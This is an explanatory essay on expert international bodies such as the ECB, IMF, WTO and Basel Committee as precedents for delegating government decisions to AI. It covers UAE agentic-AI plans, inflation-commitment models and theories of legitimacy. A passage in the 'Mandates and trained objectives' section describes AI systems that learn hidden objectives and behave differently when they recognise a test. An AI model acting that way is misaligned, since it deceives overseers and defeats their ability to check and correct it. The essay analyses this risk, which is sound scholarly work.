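# Supranational technocracy as a precedent for delegating governance to AI systems

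## Expert international bodies and AI systems in government

Supranational technocracy is the practice of leaving public decisions to expert bodies above the state. The people who run these bodies hold power because of their expertise and not because voters elected them, and the bodies' decisions or standards bind or strongly constrain member governments. National governments (the principals) delegate decision-making power to such a body (the agent) on conditions that cover what it may decide and by what procedure.

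Most democracies leave interest rates to a central bank and the approval of medicines to a regulator, and the European Union has close to 40 agencies, whose work ranges from food safety to border control. *Borders of Technocracy* (Fjørtoft, 2023) describes such delegation as breaking the "chain of command" that runs from citizens to elected officials and on to the administration. Voters who dislike a minister's decision can vote against the minister, but they cannot vote against the central bankers who set interest rates. Whether expertise can make up for that loss is a dispute about legitimacy, meaning what makes rule acceptable.

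Some governments have begun to delegate parts of their work to AI systems. This broadly resembles delegation to expert international bodies. In both cases, an elected or hereditary government gives a task to an agent that may know more about it than ministers do and that voters cannot remove. International bodies have done such work for decades, so their record can be examined.

### Four expert bodies

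The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro (21 as of January 2026) and supervises their largest banks. Its Governing Council, which decides on rates, consists of the governors of those countries' central banks, who are appointed under national law, and the six members of the ECB's Executive Board. The European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state or government, appoints the board members for non-renewable eight-year terms. The EU treaties give the ECB its power and forbid governments to give it instructions. Its rate decisions don't need any parliament's approval, and no national government can reverse them.

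The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that have run short of the foreign currency they need for imports and debts. Its Executive Board, made up of 25 directors elected by member countries singly or in groups, conducts its daily business. The Board usually decides by consensus. According to the IMF, when the Board votes, a country's weight depends largely on its quota, roughly its financial stake in the Fund. The Board also appoints the managing director for a renewable five-year term, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Simplified view of IMF governance* (2015).

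The IMF binds borrowers through loan conditions. It pays out most loans in instalments and ties them to policy steps that the government has agreed to take. The government must complete some of these steps before it receives any money. Other conditions are numerical limits, such as a ceiling on what the government may borrow from its own central bank. The IMF's Board reviews progress at intervals, and if a country misses a limit, the Board can grant a waiver when it believes the programme will still succeed. In May 2026 the Board released $1.2 billion to Pakistan after the government had accepted a dozen new conditions, as Rana reported in *IMF approves $1.2b lifeline with new strings attached* (2026). No state has to take the money, but a government whose reserves are running out may have no other lender, so its consent, though legally valid, is often given with little practical choice.

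The World Trade Organization (WTO) has people who act as judges, though it does not call them that. When one member government accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel, usually of three people, hears the case. If the two sides cannot agree on the panellists, the WTO's director-general picks them. Appeals go to an Appellate Body of seven people, whom the member governments appoint by consensus for four-year terms, renewable once. A ruling takes effect unless every member government, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the losing government keeps the offending measure, the WTO can authorise trade retaliation against it. However, the United States has blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, and in December 2019 the Body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. Since then, a losing government has been able to stall a ruling by appealing, because the Body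 cannot hear the appeal.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards for banks, above all for how much capital they must hold (the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any). Its 45 members are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a guide from the Polish financial regulator KNF. The members send their own senior officials. A group of central bank governors and heads of supervision oversees the Committee and appoints its chair for three years, renewable once.

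Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. It decides by consensus, after a public consultation that normally lasts 90 days, and its members commit to putting each standard into national law by a set date. A bank in Warsaw therefore obeys Polish and EU law rather than the Committee. The Committee still meets the definition of a supranational body given above, because its standards constrain member governments in practice. Countries outside the Committee also adopt its standards.

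### From advice to binding decisions

"Delegating governance to AI" covers both asking a language model to tidy a memo and letting software set a person's tax bill. The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to ask what happens if no one acts after the system produces its output.

| Role of the AI system | If no person acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and analysis | Nothing happens | A summary of a bill for a minister |
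| Recommendation | Nothing happens | The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor |
| Default decision | The output takes effect unless a person steps in first | Risk levels in Spanish domestic violence cases |
| Binding decision with override | The output takes effect, and a person can reverse it later | Automated tax assessments in Germany |
| Binding decision without override | The output takes effect, and nobody can reverse it | No clear public case |

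An AI system has an advisory role if a person must adopt its output before it takes effect (the first two rows), and a binding role if the output takes effect by itself (the other three). Default decisions are easy to mistake for advisory ones because an official is nominally in charge throughout. In Spain, the police program VioGén assigns a risk level to each reported case of domestic violence, and that level stands unless an officer raises it. Since 2017, German law has let tax offices issue assessments entirely by computer when nothing in the file calls for an official's attention. If the taxpayer objects, a person reviews the case. Both programs are older and simpler than the AI models of 2026, but they have the same legal role that an AI system would have in their place.

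The four international bodies fit on the same scale. A Basel standard is advice until a legislature or regulator adopts it. A WTO ruling is a default decision with an extraordinarily high bar for stopping it, at least when the appeal stage works. An ECB rate decision binds, and the governments it affects have no override. (IMF conditions fit less neatly, because the borrower signs up to them.)

The Basel case also shows the limit of such a scale. The Committee's output has the least formal force of the four, yet governments across the world have written it into law. Advice that nearly everyone follows can shape policy as much as a command does. Assessing an AI adviser would therefore mean checking how often ministers depart from its recommendations, as well as whether they are allowed to.

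### The United Arab Emirates

Most existing uses of AI in government are advisory, even in the most ambitious recent programme, at least at its top level. In September 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates launched a Cabinet AI Advisor made up of 32 specialised AI advisers. They analyse the policies and laws that come before the Cabinet, estimate their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare practice abroad and recommend a course, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The system draws on an approved set of sources and also helps ministers follow up on decisions already taken.

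This is recommendation, the second row of the table. Members of a government-run experts' programme described it that way in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026) ("Emirati experts"), a report from the state news agency. They expected the system to support ministers without replacing people in decision-making. One of them, Sultan Al Raeesi, added that AI's growing role in policy needs clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. They are not independent observers, but their account matches the official description of what the system does.

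At the same meeting, the Cabinet also approved a "system to issue Cabinet decisions", supported by AI agents and the new adviser, to keep work continuous and decisions swift. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of steps without a person directing each one. The Cabinet promised a "governed framework" for the system but did not explain who must sign a decision before it goes out. This makes the system harder to classify, because it would be advisory if a minister signs each decision but a default if decisions go out unless a minister objects.

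In a second advisory case within weeks, the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, held its first meeting using an AI platform. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that the tools informed the discussion of public programmes and that the council's chairman, Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, gave the approvals.

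The plans go further below cabinet level. In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". He said in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". The government would also judge ministers and directors general on how well and how quickly they adopted the change.

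In May the Cabinet chose to convert general public services and services for citizens, residents and businesses first, and put each minister or head of entity in charge of the team doing the work, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The early phases dealt with transactions such as tax auditing and procurement, and 50 federal entities began 90-day sprints in June to build their own agents, the newsletter Middle East AI News reported. By August the work had extended to policy-making and strategic foresight. The workshop that opened this stage had "human leads, AI enables" as its guiding principle, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

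In November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a platform called FedAI, where federal entities can build, run and share AI agents behind a single secure gateway. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* lists the targets, which include training 80,000 federal employees and cutting the time government operations take by at least half. Two days later the government named the platform's first 17 partners, Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap*.

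In April, the UAE's stated aim was autonomous decision-making, but by November it was to move to working models "supported by" AI agents across half of operations, services and procedures. The new wording is closer to the advisory end of the scale, but a change in wording alone is weak evidence of a change in plans. Half of operations also does not mean half of decisions, since a single procurement may involve dozens of steps, most of them clerical. An agent might only advise, for example by flagging a suspicious tax return for an inspector, or it might make the decision itself and send the taxpayer a demand. The UAE's announcements do not specify how many agents of each kind it will run.

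A minister whose own assessment depends on adopting AI quickly has some reason to follow the AI's recommendations and may seldom use a formal power to overrule it, which would make that power less valuable. A system's job title is also a poor guide to where it belongs on the scale. Albania, for instance, gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025.

### When a precedent carries over

A precedent from expert bodies carries over to AI systems only if the condition that made a mechanism work in the first case is present in the second. An AI system resembles an expert committee in some ways and differs from it in others, so the success of independent central banks or the breakdown of the WTO's court is not enough to predict how an independent AI system or an AI regulator would fare. Applying either precedent requires working out how the arrangement produced its effect and what that depended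 on.

Countries write Basel standards into law although nothing compels them to, partly because of who agrees to the standards. The Basel Committee's Charter asks members to send senior officials with the authority to commit their institutions, so the people who agree to a standard are largely the people who will apply it at home. An AI system might draft a better standard, but it has no institution to commit, so the Committee's success would be no reason to expect governments to adopt the AI system's text. The precedent would apply again if the same officials debated the draft and agreed to it as their own.

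A failed test therefore removes one argument for delegating to AI without proving that delegation is a bad idea, and a change in the design can sometimes restore that argument. Warnings have to pass the same test. The Appellate Body stopped working because its members serve fixed terms and a single government could block their replacements. An AI system has no seats to fill, so it could not fail in exactly that way. But it needs computing power, maintenance and periodic updates, and the warning would still apply if one government could veto those.

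## Why governments hand decisions to outside experts

Governments hand decisions to outside experts mainly to save effort and to make their promises believable. The two aims call for different designs. A government that wants help can keep control of the helper, but a government that wants people to trust its promise has to give some control up. (A wish to avoid blame for unpopular policies is a further motive, which Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, include in their list of reasons.)

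### Saving effort

The older explanation for delegation is that politicians don't know enough to design technical policies. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, thought this incomplete because elected politicians write very detailed tax law, and parliaments and ministries routinely hire consultants or employ their own experts. A government that lacks knowledge can buy advice and still make the decision itself.

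The difficulty of reaching agreement explains more of why governments delegate. A parliament may easily agree that rivers should be clean. Agreement gets harder once the bill lists which factories must install filters and what each will pay, because those who stand to lose can now see it. Legislators who pass a general law and leave the details to an agency avoid that fight and have more time for other bills.

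AI models make technical advice much cheaper. This strengthens the case for consulting them but weakens the case for giving them power, since a ministry that can buy expertise when it needs it has less need to hand the decision to whoever has that expertise. Advice also does not remove the need for political bargaining. If an AI system drafts filter rules for 400 factories and parliament must adopt them, legislators still have to agree on the list. They avoid that bargaining only if the draft takes effect without their vote, which would make the system's decisions binding.

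Delegating to save effort works as long as the government can tell whether the work is any good. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that existing delegation depends on a principal who can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the power back. Rost is concerned about a future AI system far more capable than any human institution, which would understand its principal much better than the principal understood it. For many present uses, governments still seem able to meet these conditions. Tax officials, for example, can check a sample of automated assessments by hand. Long-range forecasts are harder to assess because their errors may take years to show, though ministers have the same trouble with human forecasters.

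### Promises that are tempting to break

Some promises fail even when the government that makes them is competent and well-meaning. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they know that the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build there anyway, and the government pays for the dams.

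In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) called a plan inconsistent if it is best today but stops being best once other people have acted on it. They stressed that short-sightedness does not cause the problem, since the policymaker in their theory takes the whole future into account and still ends up with a worse result than a fixed rule would have given. The background paper for their shared 2004 Nobel Prize describes the problem as a general one that affects tax rates as well as monetary policy.

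Elections add to the difficulty, because a parliament cannot bind the next one. Majone gives the example of a water or power company, whose pipes and plants are useless anywhere else. Once the company has built them, politicians may be tempted to win votes by forcing its prices below its long-run costs. A company that expects this invests too little. In the nineteenth century, American cities usually regulated their own utilities. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty states moved that power from city politicians, who were the most tempted to force prices down, to state commissions. Some economic historians believe the purpose was to stop cities from imposing rules that would scare off investment.

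Majone used the same reasoning to explain delegation above the state. If European governments had only agreed among themselves to fine industrial polluters, each national regulator would have had a reason to go easy on its own country's firms, and the other governments could not easily have checked. Supervision by the European Commission, the EU's executive, made each government's promise more believable to the others.

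### The inflation promise in numbers

Economists have worked out the argument most fully for inflation. Firms and workers agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire more people. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of the government's debts. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) calculated that one extra percentage point of surprise inflation would have cut the real value of the American public debt of 1981 by about $10 billion.

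A simple model shows where this leads. Society's loss in a given year is

π² + λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation, measured from the rate that would be best for society, and y is output relative to its normal level. The government wishes for a higher output, k, because taxes and other distortions keep people from working as much as would be good for the economy. The number λ is the weight on output compared with inflation. Output depends on how far inflation surprises people:

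y = b(π − πᵉ) + ε

Here πᵉ is the inflation the public expects, b is the strength of the surprise effect, and the last term, ε, is a shock that averages zero over time, such as a jump in oil prices. The government sees the shock before it acts, but the people who set wages do not.

In a year without a shock, with λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps its promise, output stays normal and the loss is 0.5 × 4² = 8. If it lets inflation rise to 1.33 instead, output also rises by 1.33 and the loss drops to 5.33, so the government will break its promise.

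Wage-setters can work this out too, so they expect inflation above zero. For any given expectation, the government's best choice is π = λb(k − y). On average nobody is surprised and output is normal (y = 0), so average inflation settles at λbk, which is 2 with these numbers. The government gets inflation without extra output, and its loss in a year without a shock is 4 + 8 = 12. In Barro and Gordon's own model, too, the loss is smallest when the government cheats a trusting public, larger when everyone keeps to a rule, and largest when the policymaker has discretion and the public is wary.

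*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed handing the decision to someone who worries more about inflation than society does. A delegate with λ = 0.1 brings average inflation down to 0.4 but lets output fall further after a bad shock. Output after a shock is ε/(1 + λb²), so when ε = −3 the government would let prices rise enough to limit the fall in output to 2, compared with 2.73 under the delegate.

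| Who decides | Average inflation | Output when ε = −3 | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, λ = 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 15 |
| Delegate, λ = 0.1 | 0.4 | −2.73 | 11.95 |
| Delegate, λ = 0 | 0 | −3 | 12.5 |

The last column uses society's own weight of 0.5 throughout and assumes shocks with a standard deviation of 3. Both the gain and the drawback come from the delegate's different priorities. If the delegate shared the government's priorities exactly, inflation would be the same as under the government. A delegate who ignored output altogether would let shocks move it too much, which fits Rogoff's result that the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite.

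It may be possible to get the gain with less harm to output. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes a delegate who gives output the same weight as society does but has an inflation target below the best rate. With the numbers above, a target two points too low would bring average inflation to the best rate, and a shock of −3 would still reduce output by only 2. This works perfectly only if unemployment does not linger from one year to the next. The delegate's aims must still differ from the government's, in this case through a lower inflation target.

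Scholars disagree about how much of this explains real central banks. Thatcher and Stone Sweet report the political scientist Katherine McNamara's objections that independent central banks do not always bring lower inflation, and that Western European governments introduced them in the 1990s, when inflation was already very low. She argues that governments did so largely because independence fitted the economic ideas of the time. The Maastricht Treaty also made central bank independence a condition for joining the euro. The spread of independent central banks is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism works, just as widespread adoption of AI by governments would be weak evidence that AI governs well.

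### Short leads and trustees

In the model, the delegate helps only if the government cannot overrule it. Thatcher and Stone Sweet call an agent's freedom its "zone of discretion", which is the powers it has received minus its principals' means of steering it or reversing its actions.

A closely controlled agent has a small zone of discretion. Many national regulators work this way, because governments and parliaments set their budgets every year and can undo their decisions by ordinary legislation, or sometimes by a minister's order. A trustee has a very large zone of discretion and often has power over the governments that created it, as the European Central Bank does.

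An organisation can act as a trustee in only some of its work. The European Commission is a trustee when it enforces the competition rules in the EU treaties, because only the EU's courts or a change to the treaties can reverse its decisions. When it applies ordinary EU legislation, governments and the European Parliament have more ways to correct it.

In theory, close supervision does little harm when a government delegates only to gain expertise, but it defeats the purpose when the government delegates to make its commitments credible. Yet Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation and found, to his surprise, that legal constraints on the Commission were generally associated more with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. Governments seem to keep some control even over agents whose value lies in their independence.

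An AI system can make binding decisions while remaining under close government control. Germany's automated tax assessments are binding, for example, but the authorities can have the software rewritten. To serve as a trustee, a system would have to be outside the control of the government that wants people to trust its promise.

### Who can change the instructions

A government that can appoint a delegate may also be able to dismiss it. The economist Bennett McCallum made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). If a government cannot commit itself to low inflation, it cannot commit itself to a contract with a central banker either, so such contracts "merely relocate" the temptation. Bilbiie (2006) used a formal model to reach a similar conclusion, that the best delegation arrangement itself requires commitment. Making the banker harder to replace solves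 the problem completely only if the government is infinitely averse to changing the contract.

Delegation can be worthwhile even if it only partly solves the credibility problem. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff took seriously the view that a central bank is a "mere veil" for the government behind it, but he pointed out that taking back its powers requires hearings and debate. Surprise inflation works only until people adjust, so a government that needs two years to recover control has little to gain if most wages are up for renewal within one. In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo answered McCallum similarly, showing how political institutions can slow the rewriting of a delegation contract, reduce the gain from rewriting it, or rule out rewriting it at all.

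*The limits of delegation* (2003) provides some evidence that central bank independence is more likely to make policy credible where several political actors can each block a change, and that politicians there are less likely to replace the bank's governor. The effect grows as those actors disagree more.

Supranational bodies take this furthest. The European Central Bank is even more independent than the German Bundesbank on which governments modelled it, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. Its mandate is in the EU treaties, which member states can amend only unanimously. A finance minister who wanted to change the mandate to allow slightly higher inflation before an election would need the consent of 26 other governments, some of which would certainly refuse. The bank's promise to keep inflation low is believable largely because of that obstacle, since its staff's expertise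 would not be enough if one minister could tell them what to do.

Suppose a finance ministry lets its own AI system set interest rates and instructs it to use a λ of 0.1. If wage-setters trust the arrangement, they expect inflation of 0.4. Once they have fixed wages, the ministry can raise λ to 0.5 for a single decision. Inflation then rises to 1.47, output rises 1.07 above normal, and society's loss for the year falls from 8.16 to 6.45. But wage-setters can foresee this, so they expect inflation of 2 from the start, and the strict instructions achieve nothing. Their expectations depend on the λ of whoever can edit the instructions, so a ministry that can easily rewrite them has made no binding commitment, however capable the system is.

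The ministry might keep its promise to protect its reputation. In Barro and Gordon's model, the public punishes a broken promise by expecting high inflation in the following period. If the promise was zero inflation, the punishment is as large as the gain from cheating, but it comes later and so counts for less, and the promise fails. A promise of moderately low inflation can hold. But reputation works the same way for a minister who sets rates personally, so it is not a reason to bring in an AI system. It also depends on people noticing when the government cheats. People notice inflation, but few would notice a small change to a system that picks which companies to audit.

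The United Arab Emirates' programme illustrates the difference. Federal entities there build their own agents and can presumably alter them too, unless some outside rule prevents it. This control suits the government's stated aims of speed and efficiency, but it would weaken a promise to foreign investors that the tax authority will never single them out.

An AI system can also be controlled by means other than its written instructions. The company that supplies the model may be able to change its behavior with an update, and a government may be able to switch it off or stop applying its decisions. If any one of these powers is weakly restricted, a promise that relies on the system is weak too.

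### Mandates and trained objectives

Instructions that nobody can change may still not produce the intended behaviour. A central bank's mandate is short, and people have to interpret it because no legislator can foresee every shock. Rogoff noted that economists understood how to respond to oil shocks much better in the 1980s than they would have in 1960. A detailed law would have missed such cases, while a vague exception for emergencies invites abuse. Central bankers fill the gaps with judgement, and outsiders who read the mandate differently can argue with them or go to court.

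An AI system also has to interpret its written instructions, and it does so with tendencies acquired in training that may differ from what its developers wanted. Rost draws on research into trained models that develop their own objectives, which can diverge from the training objective. Such a model may appear to share its developers' aims during evaluation but pursue other goals once in use.

The inflation model shows how an error of this kind could stay hidden. A government might want a system with λ = 0.1 and k = 4, but training might produce one with λ = 0.4 and k = 1. Average inflation is λbk, which is 0.4 for both. The two systems make identical decisions in calm years, so no amount of data from those years can distinguish them. When a shock of −3 arrives, the intended system would let output fall by 2.73 and inflation rise to 0.67. The actual system lets output fall by 2.14 and inflation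 rise to 1.26. Some people might prefer that result, but it differs from what the government promised.

Human appointees raise a milder version of this worry, since the public can never be certain what a central banker wants. Rogoff thought that people could learn a good deal from a candidate's career, friends and past statements. An AI system has no such biography, but its owners can run it through thousands of simulated recessions before it makes any real decisions, which would be impractical with a human candidate. Such a test would easily distinguish the two systems above. It would be much less reassuring for a system that can recognise a test and behaves differently during one.

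### Joint control

Several governments could share control of an AI system instead of leaving it to a single ministry. They could publish its instructions, fix them by treaty and allow changes only by common consent. Kydland and Prescott wanted similar limits on economic policy. They preferred simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and suggested that changes to monetary and tax rules might take effect only after two years.

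An AI system could fit that description rather well. Inspectors could check that the copy in use matches the copy the governments approved, which is impossible with a committee's state of mind. It would also have no career to protect. Majone observed that many European Commissioners return to politics at home after their time in Brussels, and that this makes pressure from their own governments hard to resist. (The engineers who maintain the system would still have careers, so they would need protection of their own.)

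Joint control would supply the condition that the ministry's private system lacked, but it would do the same for a committee of economists under the same treaty. The commitment comes from the other governments' veto, so anyone who prefers the AI system to the committee needs another reason, such as lower cost or easier inspection.

Publishing the instructions would not be enough either, because they do not include the tendencies the model acquired in training. The governments would have to freeze the model itself and agree on every update. They would then face a severe form of Rogoff's problem of the unforeseen shock, and would probably want an emergency exception, as Kydland and Prescott did. If any one government could declare the emergency, it could also use the exception to break the promise. If all of them had to agree, a system that had learned the wrong objective would keep making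 decisions until the last government consented.

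## Does expertise give a right to decide?

Joint control by treaty can make a promise believable, but it does not explain why citizens should accept the resulting decisions. A Portuguese borrower may trust the European Central Bank to control inflation as promised and still ask what entitles its council to set interest rates that affect the cost of a mortgage. The usual answer is that central bankers know more about money than voters do. Whether this expertise justifies their power to decide depends on what makes authority acceptable.

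### Voice, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf named two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' influence over decisions, through fair elections, high turnout and public debate. Output legitimacy comes from results, as when people accept a government because it keeps the peace or makes them better off. Vivien Schmidt, another scholar of the EU, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how openly and competently officials turn citizens' wishes into policy, and on whether they answer for their conduct and consult the people affected.

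An interest-rate decision can draw on input, throughput and output legitimacy. Voters elect the governments that choose the ECB's board (input), the bank publishes its reasons and its president answers questions in the European Parliament (throughput), and prices stay stable (output). Voters' influence is indirect and weak, so the bank relies mainly on results. Schmidt doubted that good procedure could make up for voters' lack of influence or for poor results, though secrecy or corruption can discredit a body even when voters have influence and results are good.

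### The dispute over the European Union

Scholars have argued for decades over whether the EU has a democratic deficit. Critics point out that the European Parliament, the only EU institution that citizens elect directly, cannot propose laws. Ministers who meet in Brussels escape some of the scrutiny they would face at home, and European elections are mostly about national politicians and issues.

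Majone thought such critics applied the wrong standard. In his view, the EU mainly corrects market failures, for instance with safety rules for goods, and such corrections can leave nearly everyone better off. If a majority controlled the rules, the winners of each election could change them in their own favour. Regulators need a narrow mandate, a duty to give reasons and review by courts. But Majone thought elected majorities should make decisions that take from one group to give to another.

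Andrew Moravcsik reached a similar conclusion by looking at how little the EU can do alone. Its budget is about 1% of its members' combined income. Most proposals become law only if national ministers and the Parliament agree, and courts can later strike those laws down. National democracies also shelter central banks and courts from elections, so Moravcsik saw no reason to hold the EU to a stricter test.

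Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix answered Giandomenico Majone and Andrew Moravcsik in 2006. Their main objection was that nobody in the EU competes for power with a rival programme. Voters work out what they want partly by hearing parties attack each other's plans, so a policy that suits people's present opinions might not survive an open argument. Even if officials choose well today, nothing reliably keeps their choices in line with what people want unless rivals can replace them. Citizens who dislike an EU policy also have no opposition to back, as they would in national politics, so they can do little except turn against the EU itself.

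Much of this disagreement depends on how many decisions leave some people worse off. Majone's argument works well for a common seat belt standard, which harms few people. It is weaker when the EU opens a postal monopoly to competition, because postal workers who lose their jobs have good reason to want to vote for someone who opposes the decision.

The same condition applies to AI. An AI system that schedules bridge inspections under a narrow mandate takes little power away from voters, but one that decides which towns lose their hospital takes away a lot, however accurate its forecasts. In the United Arab Emirates, citizens would lose less in either case because ministers there do not depend on winning elections.

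### When the results were bad

From 2010 the European Commission, the ECB and the IMF jointly set the terms on which Greece could borrow, including cuts to pensions and public wages. In a 2013 review of the first loan, the IMF compared its forecasts with what had happened. It had expected the Greek economy to shrink by 5.5% between 2009 and 2012, but the economy shrank by 17%. Unemployment reached 25% in 2012, against a forecast of 15%.

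In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the lenders' latest terms in a referendum. About a week later their government agreed to a similar package.

An elected government with such a record can at least say that voters chose it and can remove it, but the lenders had little except results to justify their authority. Rost, drawing on Scharpf, describes this as a general weakness of the EU, which depends almost entirely on output legitimacy and so has a fragile claim to authority when people dispute its results.

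The results were also hard to judge, because nobody could test the claim by the programme's defenders that Greece would have fared worse if it had gone bankrupt and left the euro. The programme also determined how much of the cost fell on Greek pensioners and how much on foreign creditors, which Majone's own rule would have left to elected majorities.

Experts won back some trust during the crisis. In July 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro, and borrowing costs in Spain and Italy later fell sharply. Output legitimacy can therefore recover, but it tends to fail in a crisis, when those in charge ask people for sacrifices. A government that adopted an AI system purely for its better results would run the same risk.

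### From knowing to ruling

Being right about Greece would not have given the lenders a right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), where he was arguing with the economist Bryan Caplan over whether economists should get more votes because they know best.

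In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones those are. But knowing what should be done does not settle who should rule. A patient can agree to follow a doctor's orders, but most people never consented to the government that rules them, so its authority must have a basis other than consent.

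An argument for rule by experts therefore needs a further premise, that knowledge gives a right to rule. Estlund holds that a wide range of reasonable citizens must be able to accept this premise. Rule by university graduates fails this test. Graduates differ from other people in class and background and may share unnoticed biases, so a reasonable person could doubt that they would govern well for everyone.

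Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that knowing best is a better reason to be in charge than being more numerous. Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people too. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan goes further, arguing that Estlund's objections would defeat every plausible form of government, including democracy. Jason Brennan, whom Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues that keeping uninformed people from power over others does not require claiming that expertise alone entitles anyone to power.

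These replies weaken Estlund's case for preferring majorities, but they do not show that expertise alone gives a right to decide. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) argues that Estlund fails to block every form of rule by the knowledgeable, but it too concludes that greater expertise does not necessarily warrant greater authority.

Estlund meant the question to be answerable. A central banker can answer it without claiming to know best, by pointing to the law or treaty that elected parliaments approved and can change. They chose a banker for the job because of expertise, but the banker's authority comes from the law. An elected parliament could authorise an AI system in the same way. High test scores would be a reason to do so, but not a substitute for the vote. Promoters of AI-driven candidates and parties sometimes skip this step, and *Synthetic political actors* describes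 their appeals to efficiency and neutrality.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction for COMPAS, a much simpler program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The court let judges consult the program but not let it determine the sentence, and it required warnings about the program's limits. Rost sees the ruling as Estlund's distinction in practice and adds that the distinction depends on judges still being able to form their own view of the case.

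### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's account of authority gives expertise a stronger claim. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate for people who would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trusting their own judgement. For example, a captain entering an unfamiliar harbour has good reason to avoid the rocks and will do so more reliably by following the local pilot.

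Two further conditions limit this. Getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself, which rules out choosing someone's spouse. People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani treats the second condition as a weak point of the theory, because it requires people to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority improves their conduct.

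Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* explains why it is difficult to base political authority on expertise. Deferring to an expert helps only if it makes up for the citizen's shortcomings, and a citizen who cannot judge policies may be no better at judging experts. Suppose a citizen is right about policy 70% of the time. One adviser is right 90% of the time, and another, who sounds just as confident, is right only 30% of the time. Deferring helps only if the citizen picks the better adviser more than two-thirds of the time. If the citizen picks correctly 70% of the time, deferring raises the share of right answers from 70% to just 72%. Citizens would also pick different advisers, so no single expert would gain authority over everyone.

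The service conception may also overlook the importance of fair elections. Hershovitz's *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. People often think they should obey a law they voted against because the vote was fair, even if they believe they would act better without it.

Raz's theory gives limited support to delegating decisions to AI. People could benefit from following a system without understanding how it reasons, but they would need a track record they could judge for themselves. Monetary policy offers one, since anyone can compare inflation with the target.

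### Sætra's defence of an AI technocracy

*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) starts from a thought experiment in which a society finds a box that takes in goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests the box clearly beats human experts, but nobody can work out how it arrives at its policies. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

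The argument has three premises. A society should first settle its basic values through politics and judge policies by them. It should then adopt the policies that best serve those values. And AI is better than people at finding such policies in certain areas, including complex economic questions. Sætra did not think the third premise was true of AI in 2020, when the evidence came largely from board games and simulated tax systems, and said the argument would not hold until the premise became true. Five objections follow.

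The first objection is that people need politics to flourish, a view often attributed to Aristotle. Sætra replies that few people are now active in politics, and that Aristotle can also be read as ranking the philosopher's life above the statesman's. Politics might even attract more people if it were about basic values rather than technical detail.

The second objection is that people will reject a government in which they have no part. Sætra answers that citizens would still set the goals on equal terms and could help design the system. In the WeBuildAI project, participants helped build an algorithm for distributing donated food, which made deliveries more efficient and seemed fairer to the people involved.

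This reply relies on separating goals cleanly from means, which is hard to do. In the inflation model, citizens might vote for stable prices and plentiful jobs without choosing λ, the weight on output. Whether λ is 0.1 or 0.5 determines how many people lose their jobs after an oil shock. If citizens don't choose the weight, the system or its designers will, and that choice is political even though it looks like a technical setting.

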